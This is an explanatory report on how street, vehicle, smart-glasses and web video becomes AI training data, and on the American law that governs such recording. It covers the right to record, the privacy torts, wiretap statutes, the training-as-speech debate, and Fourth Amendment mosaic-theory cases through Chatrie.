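# Recording in Public Places and the Governance of Video Used to Train AI

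## How footage of public places becomes training data

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images and video. A vision model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these by running examples, called training data, through the program and correcting its mistakes. A model that has to notice pedestrians at crossings needs examples of them, so developers look for recordings of real streets, and the people on those streets end up in the data. Most of them are bystanders, meaning people who are recorded but neither operate the camera nor agreed to the recording.

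Suppose a city camera records a woman crossing a junction. The city may store the footage in a form that people can search by time and place, licence plate, or what the picture shows. A developer may train a model on it, and someone may use a model to count people, follow them from camera to camera or identify them. These four acts don't always happen together. A police force can use a face-matching model that its supplier trained on photographs from the web, and a traffic researcher can train a model that nobody ever uses on individuals. Police may also use a model trained partly on the woman's image to identify a man who has no connection to her, which makes it hard to judge training only by its effect on the people in the footage.

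The law also distinguishes between these acts. American courts mostly allow recording on a public street, and constitutional disputes begin when police search a large store of recordings. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers measuring faces and bodies. European data protection law can apply to all four acts, with conditions that depend on their purpose. Purpose matters because training is often a secondary use, meaning a use other than the one the footage was recorded for. The city installed its camera to watch traffic, but the developer wants the footage as training examples.

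### One clip from a street camera

Milestone Systems, a Danish maker of security camera software, runs Project Hafnia, a library of real-world video for AI developers. The company's *Transforming VLM development with Project Hafnia* (2025) describes in detail how such footage becomes training data. The company wanted to fine-tune a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and produces text about them, for traffic scenes. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on narrower material. Milestone started with more than 750,000 hours of traffic footage, which would take about 85 years to watch nonstop.

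The 750,000 hours of footage were too much to sort by eye, so the engineers first had software turn them into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model uses to represent an image or a clip. The individual numbers mean little, but the closeness of two lists shows how similar the model finds the images or clips. A common measure of closeness treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 for two views of the same wet motorway and lower for a motorway and a kitchen. Using existing notes on weather and camera type, the engineers picked out examples of what they wanted, which they called "golden clips", and then retrieved the clips with the closest embeddings, which cut the footage to 10,000 hours.

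Whether two embeddings are "close" depends on how developers trained the embedding model. If they trained it to place photographs of the same face close together in any light, and photographs of different faces far apart, its embeddings can serve as biometric templates, which are measurements of a face or body made so that a person can be recognised. Facial recognition compares these templates to verify or find an identity. Person re-identification matches the same figure across cameras by appearance, without needing a name. Milestone used its embeddings to find kinds of scene, and nothing in its account suggests that it made templates of anyone. Still, the selection step made the whole collection searchable by content, including the nearly 99 per cent that never reached the model, so the index included footage of bystanders even when their clips were rejected.

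Labelling comes next. Milestone had existing vision-language models write captions for about 120,000 five-minute video files. It prompted the models with facts about each camera, such as that it overlooked three lanes of a highway. A language model then cleaned up the captions, and people checked samples. The captions may include descriptions of bystanders.

Flock Safety is an American company whose licence plate readers photograph passing vehicles and store the plate, time and place in a database that police can search. Cox (2025), in *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI*, reported on labelling instructions and an online work panel that the company had exposed by accident. Flock had hired workers through the freelancing site Upwork, some of them in the Philippines, to review and categorise footage that included people and vehicles in the United States. Their tasks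 included categorising vehicles, according to Wilkins in *Futurism*. Cox also reported that Flock's software detects people and the clothes they wear, and that one of its patents mentions "race". This evidence is firmer than most in the field because it comes from the company's own working documents. It also shows a secondary use of footage, since the cameras recorded the cars so that police could look for them, and the same images then became training examples.

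A developer may blur or replace faces in the footage. *Sourcing video data for AI training* (Yadav, 2025), written by Milestone's technology chief, describes software that finds faces and licence plates and replaces them with synthetic ones. The software comes from brighter AI, a firm that Milestone had bought. After a face is replaced, the person's coat, walk and companions are still visible, and the file's records may still include the time and place.

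Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. The model produces a caption for a clip, and software measures the error, L, between that caption and the one in the dataset. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The parameters θ become θ − η∇L, where ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small step size. The trained model does not store the clip as a file. Footage of a bystander leaves tiny changes in parameters that all the other clips have also changed, and deleting the clip afterwards does not reverse those changes. However, models do sometimes memorise single examples closely enough to reproduce them.

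Release can mean the model, the footage, or both. Security World Market reported that cities in Project Hafnia, which Genoa joined, would get both the processed dataset and the fine-tuned model under a controlled-access licence. The difference matters to a bystander because everyone who receives the dataset also receives her picture, while a model trained on it does not pass it on unless the model has memorised it.

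### Where the footage comes from

City cameras are the most obvious source. Jensen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence & Surveillance*, says Hafnia holds over 150,000 hours of footage from Europe and the United States, with more than 569 million labelled data points, all of it "fully anonymised". Jensen leads the product at Milestone, so this is the seller's description. The 2025 figure was higher, at 750,000 hours, probably because it counted raw footage and the later one counts what developers can license. Dubuque, Iowa, was one of the first contributors. Its traffic engineering manager helped the city's network grow from 20 cameras to over 1,400, according to Cities Today's *Milestone's video technology powers next-gen AI for smart cities*. Yadav credits the city's footage with raising a model's accuracy from 80 to over 95 per cent. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc)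 in Bengaluru went further and published 26,646 anonymised images from 2,800 of the city's cameras, with 1.8 million boxes drawn around vehicles, along with the models they had trained.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars have driven 200 million miles on public roads, with cameras, radar and laser sensors covering every direction. In its privacy policy, Waymo (2026) tells Europeans that it uses camera data to map roads and to "test and improve" its vehicles, and that the data may include the faces and number plates of members of the public. Its legal ground is legitimate interests, which allows processing without consent if the interests of the people recorded don't outweigh the company's. The policy sets no fixed period for keeping the footage. In City AM's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, a company representative spoke more directly about training, saying that the "massive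 multimodal AI models" Waymo trains with this data improve as the data become more diverse. A Londoner can use a form to request footage and receive a blurred clip of about 30 seconds, but Waymo needs the exact date, time and place, so the person must have noted when the car went by.

Uber also collects road video, for itself and for partners that develop self-driving cars, using cameras on ordinary vehicles that other firms own and drive. Uber states in its notice, *Responsibly collecting roadway data*, that "we do not blur faces in the training data". It explains that human drivers use cues such as eye contact or a quick turn of the head to judge whether a pedestrian will step out, and that blurring would remove these cues. Uber's contracts forbid its partners to identify or profile anyone in the footage. The company also says it will process law enforcement requests under its usual guidelines,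 so police can request footage collected for training.

Dashcams bring the two purposes even closer together. *Flock pitched turning 350,000 Uber and Lyft drivers into a roaming surveillance network* (Constantin, 2026) describes a leaked presentation in which Flock proposed to read licence plates through the dashcams of about 350,000 rideshare and delivery vehicles, via the dashcam maker Nexar. Flock, which already has more than 100,000 fixed cameras, says the parties never carried out the deal. The plan covered searching but not training. It still shows how little new hardware Flock would have needed to go from recording to searchable storage.

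Whether smart-glasses footage of a bystander is used for training depends on what the wearer does with it. In its American policy, Meta (2025) reserves the right to use photos and videos that pass through its AI assistant to improve its products, including "the models that power it". Under its British policy, which has a similar clause, Meta collects a wearer's pictures when the wearer turns on cloud processing, asks the assistant about something in view, or uploads to a service such as Instagram. According to a sheet of answers for shop staff who sell Meta's glasses, pictures that stay in the phone's gallery are not used for training, wearers are responsible for obtaining consent, and contractors sometimes review what users share with the assistant.

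A bystander's face can reach a training set because someone wearing smart glasses asked a question about the view. The bystander has no setting to change and may not know there was a camera. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts sales of Ray-Ban Meta glasses above two million and describes the small white recording light on the earlier Ray-Ban Stories as imperceptible in bright surroundings. Its survey of 232 current or potential wearers and 293 bystanders in China found that bystanders wanted more prior consent and more control over sharing than wearers were willing to give.

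Delivery and household robots carry cameras for the same reason that cars do, but robots are slow at gathering examples. One well-known robot dataset, DROID, took 50 people a year to reach 350 hours. Developers have therefore put the cameras on human heads. Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026), in *HubEgo-100K*, compare the resulting first-person datasets with their own:

| Dataset | Hours | Who recorded it, and where | Licence |
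|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 people going about daily life, 74 locations in 9 countries | Own licence agreement |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | 12,227 people, mostly in their workplaces | Open (CC BY 4.0) |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Manual workers, number not reported | Open (Apache 2.0) |

They also review scaling studies in which a robot copes better with unfamiliar places as the number of different environments and objects in its training data grows, while further demonstrations in the same environment soon stop helping. If that holds generally, developers have a reason to keep recording in new places, and so to record more people. Hub Labs, the company behind the dataset, tries to keep other people out of it. Models inspect a frame every two to six seconds and flag children, other people's faces and private text such as licence plates, and the pipeline cuts or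 withholds the flagged footage.

The people who wear the cameras for these datasets know they are recording, but they have little say over how the footage is used later. Researchers assembled Ego4D to study everyday activity, for example, but *Ego Guidance* (2026) combined Ego4D video with about 230 hours of robot recordings to train robots to handle objects.

Researchers can build video datasets from the web without filming anything. *A Camera-Native Stereo VR180 Dataset* (Lu, 2026) lists two collections of immersive video taken from the internet, one of 396,597 clips and one of about 110,000. Lu's own dataset has 1,211 clips and stills, shot mostly in public venues such as exhibitions, zoos and streets. Lu reports not asking bystanders for consent or blurring them, because the dataset was meant to provide unaltered camera files. People who appear in it can ask to be removed, but removal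 affects only later versions, not copies already downloaded.

### Why video, and what is at issue

Video records how a scene changes over time, such as what a cyclist does next, which a single photograph cannot show. Jensen identifies this as the special value of video for systems that must "predict outcomes". Developers can train a model to predict how a scene unfolds by hiding the next moment of a recording and comparing its prediction with what happened, so nobody has to label the footage. This makes it worth keeping hours of uneventful street video, which once cost money to store and had little use after a week.

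The question is whether collecting footage for training adds a danger that rules on recording and rules on use both miss. A city or a court could conclude that it adds little. If the camera was lawful and nobody uses the finished model to identify or follow people, the woman at the junction has revealed nothing that everyone on the pavement couldn't already see. But training gives companies a reason to collect more footage than any single purpose required before, and to keep it. Sorting the footage also makes it searchable, and the resulting model can be used on people who never appeared in it.

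## The American right to record in public and its limits

A company doesn't need a law authorizing it to film an American street for training data. No general federal statute forbids silently filming people in public, and individuals' privacy claims mostly fail when the person was in plain view. The Fourth Amendment restrains police and other officials, not a company filming for its own reasons. A state or city ban on filming may violate the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press from government. The amendment doesn't restrict private owners, so a shopping mall can forbid cameras in its corridors.

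### Filming the police, and filming everyone else

The right to record grew out of disputes with the police. In 2007 Simon Glik used his phone to film three Boston officers arresting someone in a public park, because he feared they were using too much force. The officers arrested Glik under the state's wiretap law, and he sued. In 2011 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that people may film officials at work in public, within reasonable limits on time, place and manner. The judges reasoned that people need information about government to discuss it, and that a private citizen has the same right to gather it as a reporter does (*Glik v. Cunniffe*, edited by Gillman, Graber and Whittington).

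A year later the Seventh Circuit gave a broader reason. Illinois allowed silent video of police officers, but anyone who recorded sound without consent risked four to fifteen years in prison. Judge Sykes wrote in *American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois v. Anita Alvarez* (2012) that the right to publish a recording would be worth little if the state could punish people for making it. She compared the Illinois law to a ban on taking notes at a public event. That reasoning could apply to any recording that someone might publish, whoever is in it, but the court's order was narrower. According to Justia's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Anita Alvarez*, it protected open recording of officers on duty in public places, and of other people whose words were "incidentally captured".

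In the most recent appellate ruling, *Massimino v. Benoit* (2026), the Second Circuit joined eight other circuits in recognising a right to record law enforcement in public. Keith Massimino had filmed the outside of a police station in Waterbury, Connecticut, from the pavement. The court agreed that the First Amendment protected him, but he lost, partly because the right was not clearly established in the circuit when officers arrested him in 2018. The court did not decide how far recording counts as speech, whether the right covers equipment that picks up more than a passer-by could see, or whether a government may restrict the filming of particular people entering or leaving a station. Reena Raggi, one of the three judges, thought that recognising even a general right to record police went further than the case required. The Supreme Court had not ruled on the question as of May 2026, according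 to Reason (2026).

The right to film shoppers is much less settled. The First and Second Circuits framed their holdings around officials. The Ninth and Eleventh refer to "matters of public interest", which can include private people but not everyone. In February 2026 federal judge Edward Chen in California rejected a claim by a man whom a park ranger had told to stop filming a family barbecue in a public park. The man suspected that the hosts were breaking park rules. Chen found that he had cited no legal authority for treating the barbecue as a matter of public interest. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No First Amendment Right to Film Others' Party in Public Park* (2026) contrasts this with a 2021 Eighth Circuit decision that struck down a city's ban on photographing children in a park. The Ninth Circuit has also sided with a reporter who covers "sideshows", street gatherings where drivers perform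 stunts. Alameda County had made it a crime to be within 200 feet of one in order to watch it, as Loy (2025) explains in *Press Freedom Prevails in Federal Appeals Court*.

A fixed camera that records all day is even less like Glik filming with his phone. Judge Christen, writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Project Veritas v. Michael Schmidt* (2025), thought it "far from obvious" that routinely deleted footage from a shop's security camera is expressive in the way a film is. The Fourth Circuit has likewise declined to hold that all recording is protected speech. A city that wanted to limit unattended cameras on its pavements would therefore have a better chance in court than one that banned people from filming with their phones. But until a legislature passes such a limit, a company does not need a constitutional right to operate these cameras.

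### Three privacy claims and a passer-by

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. Most states recognise three privacy torts that could apply to footage, and many courts take their elements from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law.

Intrusion upon seclusion requires an intentional intrusion, physical or otherwise, on a person's solitude or private affairs that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. H2O's *Nader v. General Motors Corporation*, part of an open casebook, introduces it as a tort that deals partly with how someone obtains information. Because it does not require publication, it is the most natural claim against a company that collects footage and never shows it to anyone. A passer-by usually cannot show an intrusion on her solitude or private affairs, since the *Restatement* allows people to photograph someone walking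 on a public road, where she is not in seclusion. She would also struggle to persuade a jury that appearing among thousands of others in street footage is highly offensive.

Some courts take a less rigid view of seclusion. Christen cites *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies*, in which California's supreme court held in 1999 that people can reasonably expect not to be secretly recorded even where others can overhear them. The court wrote that privacy is not "a binary, all-or-nothing characteristic". But *Sanders* involved a reporter with a hidden camera in a workplace closed to the public, so its reasoning would be hard to extend to a visible camera on a pavement.

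A claim for public disclosure of private facts requires that the defendant give publicity to a matter of someone's private life, that the publicity be highly offensive, and that the public have no legitimate interest in the matter. Training on a clip does not communicate it to the public. Releasing the dataset might, but a passer-by in the clip would still have to show that it revealed something private. A clip of her leaving a cancer clinic could suggest an illness she wants to keep private, but courts generally treat what anyone on the street could have seen as public.

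A claim for appropriation of likeness seems stronger, but it would probably fail. The tort applies when someone uses another person's name or likeness for their own benefit, and the company does use her image to build something it sells. However, courts generally ask whether the defendant exploited the value of that particular person's identity, for example by putting her face in an advertisement. Her identity adds almost nothing to a model that learns to detect pedestrians, since a stranger in the same place would have served as well. She could fairly object that the company needs thousands of such faces and profits without paying for any of them, but the tort protects an individual's identity and does not give people a share in a collection of images.

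New York sets out this claim in sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law, which forbid using a person's picture for advertising or trade without written consent. In 2015 a New York appeals court rejected a claim by people who had been secretly photographed through their apartment windows. The photographer had exhibited the pictures and offered them for sale, but the court held that the statute does not cover art, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Acclaimed Photographer's Surreptitious Taking of Photographs of Plaintiffs Through Apartment Windows* (2015). A company training a traffic model could hardly call its work art, but the people in its footage would still have to convince a court that adjusting a model's parameters uses their pictures "for trade".

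### When watching in public goes too far

An intrusion claim can sometimes succeed even if the person was in public. In the 1960s Ralph Nader, a critic of the car industry's safety record, accused General Motors of a campaign to intimidate him. According to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Nader v. General Motors Corp*, he alleged that the company's detectives had tapped his phone, questioned his friends about his private life and hired women to try to seduce him. He also said they had followed him in public. In 1970 New York's highest court, applying District of Columbia law, held that gathering information can invade privacy if the information is confidential and the means are unreasonably intrusive.

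According to Casebriefs' *Nader v. General Motors Corp*, merely observing Nader in a public place did not invade his privacy, but surveillance could be so "overzealous" that it did. Chief Judge Fuld's opinion in *Nader v. General Motors Corp* (1970) gives the example of a bank. Anyone could see Nader there, but nobody had the right to find out how much money he was withdrawing unless he let any casual observer see it. A separate opinion, reproduced in Cetient's *Nader v. General Motors Corp*, goes further and suggests that systematic surveillance in public could itself be part of a plan to intrude on someone's privacy. General Motors settled for $425,000, so no jury decided how much surveillance was too much.

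Cameras that collect training data can record as much as General Motors' detectives saw when they followed Ralph Nader, and for longer. But General Motors wanted to know about Nader, while a developer filming a junction usually has no interest in any particular person. The intrusion tort requires intent, so *Nader* applies poorly to collection alone. It applies better if someone later searches the stored footage for one person, or if a camera zooms in on what someone is typing on her phone.

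### Sound

The law restricts recording sound much more than recording pictures. The federal wiretap statute forbids intentionally recording a spoken conversation if the speakers reasonably expect that nobody is intercepting it, but allows recording with the consent of one participant. The vast majority of states also require only the consent of the person recording, according to FIRE's *Project Veritas v. Schmidt*. A reporter with a hidden recorder can use that exception, but a company with a microphone on a lamp-post cannot, because the company is not taking part in the conversation.

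Illinois once went further, with a statute that covered conversations nobody meant to keep private. Sykes describes it as probably the broadest of its kind. The state's supreme court struck it down in 2014, and the legislature replaced it with a law against secretly recording private conversations.

Oregon still forbids recording a face-to-face conversation unless everyone in it has been "specifically informed". The law does not cover silent video, photographs, or openly made recordings of public meetings, rallies, sporting events and police officers on duty. Project Veritas, a conservative group that makes undercover recordings, argued that the law violated the First Amendment. In *Project Veritas v. Schmidt* (Ikuta, 2023), a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed and struck it down. The court then reheard the case en banc and upheld the law by nine votes to two in January 2025 (ABA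 Journal, *Oregon law barring secret audio recordings does not violate First Amendment*).

Christen accepted that the group's recording was protected speech, but she used intermediate scrutiny because the law applied whatever people were talking about. That test asks whether a rule is narrowly tailored to a significant government interest and leaves people other ways to communicate. Oregon's interest was in people knowing when someone is recording them, and Christen held that it extended to private conversations in cafes and parks. She distinguished being overheard from being recorded, since a recording can be stored indefinitely, edited and shared. She also noted that recordings of a person's voice can be used as training material for deepfakes, synthetic recordings of things the person never said.

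Project Veritas asked the Supreme Court to consider, among other things, whether Oregon could restrict sound recording "in wholly public settings" (Project Veritas, 2025). The court declined to hear the case on 6 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Justices Decline to Hear Project Veritas Challenge of Oregon Law*, 2025). That decision left the law in place but did not endorse the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

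### Whether training is speech

Companies also have a broader argument against regulation, based on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), that would protect their use of footage as well as the filming. Pharmacies in Vermont sold records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, and data companies turned them into reports that helped drug makers' salespeople tailor their pitches. Vermont barred the sale and use of these records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but allowed other uses such as research. The Supreme Court struck down the law six to three. It said that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", a line the Second Circuit repeated in *Massimino*.

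The argument for protecting AI training builds on the right to record. If making a video is protected because it comes before publishing one, then processing video to produce something new should be protected too. A vision-language model produces text, so a state that could forbid training the model could suppress that text before anyone read it. The Tenth Circuit has held that collecting data about natural resources, including photographs, can be protected as the creation of speech. Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches, has used a version of this argument to defend itself against BIPA claims.

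The counterargument is that training a commercial model is conduct rather than speech, because software is adjusting millions of numbers to reduce an error and nobody receives a message from it. In a separate opinion in *Project Veritas*, Judge Mark Bennett made a similar point about pressing a record button, which he called "purely mechanical". He relied on *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on travel to Cuba even though they kept Americans from learning about the island firsthand. The Court warned that almost any restriction on action could be presented as "decreased data flow". Christen rejected the broader claim that recording is mere conduct, but she also drew a limit. She wrote that a law on logging may raise the price of the paper a book is printed on, but it is not obvious that the First Amendment applies to such a law.

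The reply is stronger for a model that steers a car or counts pedestrians than for one that writes captions or makes films. *Sorrell* doesn't settle the matter, because the justices objected that Vermont had singled out marketing and the people who did it. They suggested that a broad privacy law with a few well-justified exceptions would have been a different case. A law that forbids only the use of street footage for training therefore looks more like Vermont's than a general limit on keeping and reusing footage does. Regulation remains possible even if a court treats training as speech. The Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's notice rule even though the majority held that the recording it burdened was protected speech.

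### A month on a shopping street

Suppose a company mounts cameras with microphones on rented shopfronts along an open shopping street. It records for 30 days and trains a vision-language model on the footage. It does not publish any of the footage or make biometric templates.

A woman who walks to work along the street appears in the footage twice a day. She has no good claim over the silent footage because she was in plain view, and the company has neither publicised anything about her nor used her identity for commercial gain. If an employee later searched the archive for her coat and pieced together where she went each day, and with whom, she could argue under *Nader* that the surveillance had become overzealous. That claim would rest on the search, whether or not the company had trained a model.

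The microphones create more serious trouble. Two friends sit on a bench under a microphone, quietly discussing a medical diagnosis. If people walking past could easily hear them, a federal wiretap claim is weak. If they spoke so quietly that only a sensitive microphone could pick up the words, they still have a claim, and the company can't rely on one-party consent. The statute allows damages of $100 for each day of violation or $10,000, whichever is greater, so a month of recording could cost the company $10,000 for each friend. It also forbids knowingly using the contents of an unlawfully intercepted conversation, so the friends could argue that training on the audio was a second violation.

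In Oregon the company could be committing a crime even if the friends were speaking loudly. One example in Bennett's opinion of what the law forbids is leaving a device in a public place to secretly record other people's conversations. A sign might help, but courts have said little about what "specifically informed" requires. Recording openly doesn't solve the problem either, because the main exception covers meetings and events. An Oregon appeals court held in 1990 that a police stop in an alley was a "mere encounter" and not a meeting, and two friends on a bench seem only slightly closer to one. The company's safest course is to leave the microphones off, since deleting the sound later would not undo the recording.

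Two other claims depend on where the cameras point and how the company uses the footage. If a camera records the inside of an apartment across the street, the tenant can sue for intrusion in most states, even if the company blurs the window before training. If the company puts a recognisable clip of the woman in an advertisement for its model, she can sue for appropriation. If the microphones are off, the cameras point at the pavement and the footage is used only for training, neither she nor the friends on the bench would have a claim under any of the laws above.

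## The mosaic theory from Jones to Chatrie

Suppose the police want to know where one woman went, so they ask the company that filmed the shopping street for its whole month of footage. The Fourth Amendment did not restrict the company while it filmed for its own purposes, but it may restrict the police. If obtaining the footage is a search, they generally need a warrant, which a judge may issue only on probable cause. Otherwise, the amendment does not limit them.

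Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which agents listened to a man's calls from a public telephone booth, courts have asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. They traditionally ask this about one step of an investigation at a time, which Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, calls the sequential approach. If an officer moves a stereo in a flat and writes down its serial number, a court considers each act separately. Under this approach, an investigation involves a search only if at least one of its steps is a search.

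Under the mosaic theory, as Kerr defines it, a court looks at several police actions together and asks whether they add up to a search, even if none of them would be one alone. For example, police might need a warrant to track a car for three months but not for three minutes (Tokson 2020, *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*).

### From a beeper to a GPS tracker

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers followed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin using a radio beeper that they could detect from nearby. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car pass and the driver had "voluntarily conveyed to anyone who wanted to look" which roads he took and where he stopped. The defendant warned that this rule would let the police keep any citizen under surveillance. The Court replied that "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" might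 call for different principles, but it did not decide whether they would.

In 2004 investigators began to suspect that Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner in Washington, was running a cocaine ring. They got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the Jeep he drove, but installed it a day late and in Maryland, outside the area the warrant covered. For 28 days the tracker reported the Jeep's position every seven seconds while it was moving. The resulting 2,000 pages of data helped connect Jones to a house where police found 97 kilograms of cocaine.

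The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, threw out Jones's conviction in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), named after his co-defendant. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that a stranger might see any one of Jones's journeys, but the chance of a stranger seeing a whole month of them was "essentially nil". He concluded that the month of journeys as a whole was not exposed to the public, although each journey was. He added that a month of journeys reveals things that no single journey does. A woman's visit to a gynaecologist suggests little by itself, but if she visits a baby shop a few weeks later, the two visits suggest a pregnancy.

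When the D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case, Judge David Sentelle objected that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero". That would be a good answer if only the number of journeys mattered, but Ginsburg's example depends on their order, which is not a property of either visit alone.

All nine Supreme Court justices agreed in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that the police had conducted a search, but they disagreed about why. Justice Scalia, writing for five, relied on the physical trespass of attaching a tracker to the car. That reasoning does not protect someone filmed from a lamp-post. Justice Alito, writing for four, relied on what people expect of the police. Before computers, following a car for weeks took so many officers that it rarely happened, so people could reasonably assume that nobody was secretly cataloguing their every movement. Alito did not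 say when the tracking became a search, only that it did so before the four-week mark.

Justice Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but wrote separately that she would ask whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements so that it can learn their beliefs and sexual habits "more or less at will". Five justices had thus endorsed some version of the mosaic theory, but no majority opinion had adopted it.

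### Phone records and the third-party doctrine

Police placed the tracker on Jones's car themselves, but when they get records from a company, they can rely on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to others. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the numbers a telephone subscriber dialled. The Court reasoned in both cases that the customer had taken the risk that the company would pass the information on.

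In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered whether that reasoning extended to phone location records. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained Timothy Carpenter's records from his wireless carriers without a warrant. Each time a phone connects to a cell tower, the carrier logs the time and the tower, which gives a rough location. The police got 12,898 location points covering 127 days. The Court held that obtaining even seven days of these records was a search, and expressly left open whether obtaining a shorter period would be.

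Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the records could show much more than the tracker on Jones's car, because people leave their cars but carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. The police also did not have to choose a suspect in advance, because the phone companies had already recorded everyone's location and the records went "back in time". Roberts refused to apply the third-party doctrine because location records are far more revealing than dialled numbers, and because people do not really choose to share them, since anyone who carries a working phone produces them.

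Roberts described the ruling as narrow. It did not cover "tower dumps", in which police obtain a list of every phone that used a particular tower, or conventional tools such as security cameras. The exclusion of security cameras matters for video, although a camera that overwrites its recordings every week is a different tool from a searchable archive of footage from a whole city.

### How few points single a person out

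Judges based these claims about what location data reveal mostly on examples. The best-known measurement comes from *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), in which Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues analysed 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people in a small European country. Each record gave the hour of a call or text and the antenna that handled it. The researchers picked a few points at random from one person's records and counted how many people in the dataset had been at all of those places at those times. Four points matched only that person in 95 per cent of cases, and two points were enough for more than half of the people. Blurring the data did little to prevent this, since uniqueness fell only as roughly the one-tenth power of the resolution in time and space.

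Even if a record is unique, someone can link it to a named person only by knowing from another source, perhaps a dated photograph or a receipt, where that person was on those occasions. They can then read the rest of the record. Points drawn at random from 15 months also distinguish people better than consecutive sightings by one camera, which might all show the same queue at a bus stop. The study is therefore strong evidence that removing names from a large store of movements does not make it anonymous, but weaker evidence for Ginsburg's claim about habits, because it did not measure them. It also casts doubt on a legal threshold of several weeks, because four sightings can be enough to pick someone out.

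### Kerr's objections and the replies

Kerr agrees that courts sometimes need to strengthen old rules when technology gives the police new powers, but he argues that the mosaic theory does this in a way that judges cannot apply consistently. The three opinions in *Maynard* and *Jones* each use a different test. Ginsburg asked what a stranger might observe, Alito asked what people expect the police to do, and Sotomayor asked how much the government could learn.

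Whichever test a court picks, it has to decide which acts of surveillance to group together. Kerr imagines state officers who track a suspect for five days and federal officers who then track the same suspect for another five. If seven days of tracking counts as a search, a court must decide whether to add the two investigations together. The same question arises if one team tracks a suspect for five days, gives up, and returns years later for three more.

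Duration is just as hard to define. A tracker that runs for one hour a day over 28 days could count as 28 days of monitoring or as 28 hours. A week of tracking may reveal a great deal about a suspect who drives all day and almost nothing about one who leaves the car in the garage. If the police find evidence on day two, but tracking becomes a search only on day seven, it's unclear whether a court should exclude the evidence. Officers also cannot easily follow a rule that may retroactively turn lawful work into an unlawful search.

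Courts must also decide which technologies count. Kerr's list of possibilities includes phone records, drones, licence plate readers and public cameras, as well as officers watching from a car. If several of them count, courts must then decide whether to add together, for example, six days of GPS tracking, three of phone records and one of visual surveillance. Fairbanks reports in *Masterpiece or Mess* that by 2021 some courts had applied the theory to cameras and plate readers as well as to phones and GPS, while others had declined to use it.

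Kerr also asks which stage of surveillance the theory regulates. Traditionally, the Fourth Amendment covers acquiring information but not analysing it afterwards. But a mosaic may not exist until someone combines the pieces. If a private company collects the data and the police only analyse it, or the other way round, it is hard to say which act is the search. Kerr prefers a clear rule under which a technique is either never a search, leaving legislatures to regulate it, or always a search, as listening in on a phone booth has been since *Katz*.

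Some defenders of the theory reply that judges apply vague standards throughout Fourth Amendment law and can do so here. Kerr finds this unconvincing because those defenders rarely say what the answers should be. David Gray and Danielle Citron proposed a more definite test, which Wilson explains in *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*. Courts would ask whether a technology has the capacity for broad and indiscriminate surveillance, considering what it can do, its scale and its cost. If it does, using it would be a search however little information the police took. Courts would no longer have to count days of surveillance, but they would have to decide where one technology ends and another begins.

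Wilson's own reply, from 2021, reads *Carpenter* as mainly a rule about kinds of data. A court would first ask whether a kind of data, when aggregated, could reveal the intimate details of someone's life, and only then whether the police had obtained enough of it to do so in that case. Under Kerr's similar but stricter "Source Rule", if *Carpenter* covers a type of record, learning any fact from it is a search, even if the police look at a single entry. Records qualify if they could not have existed before digital technology, if people create them without a meaningful choice, and if they tend to reveal an intimate portrait of a life.

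Lower courts disagreed about how much phone tracking counts as a search. One New York court held that obtaining two days of past phone-location records was not a search, while another held that obtaining three days of records was. In 2019, Texas's highest criminal court held that less than three hours of live phone tracking was not a search. That same year, Washington's supreme court held that any amount of live tracking was a search, because it saw "no rational point to draw the line".

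### Two hours of Google data

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and security footage showed that he had approached from the corner of a church, apparently talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose which phones were inside a boundary on a map at a particular time. The boundary was a circle around the credit union with a radius of 150 metres.

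Google stored the information through a feature called Location History, which more than 500 million people had switched on. Google gave the police an hour of data, without names, for 19 users inside the circle. The police chose nine of them and received two hours of their location data, inside and outside the circle. They then asked for three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining this data was a search. Justice Kagan wrote for a majority that included Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for other reasons, and Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented. The majority left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant had made the search lawful.

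Kagan compared the data with the phone records in *Carpenter* and found them more precise. The tracker in *Jones* was about as precise as Location History and reported more often while the car was moving, but it could follow only a car:

| | *Jones*: tracker on a car | *Carpenter*: cell towers | *Chatrie*: Location History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 50 to 100 feet | An area of 1/8 to 4 square miles | About 20 metres, sometimes with the floor of a building |
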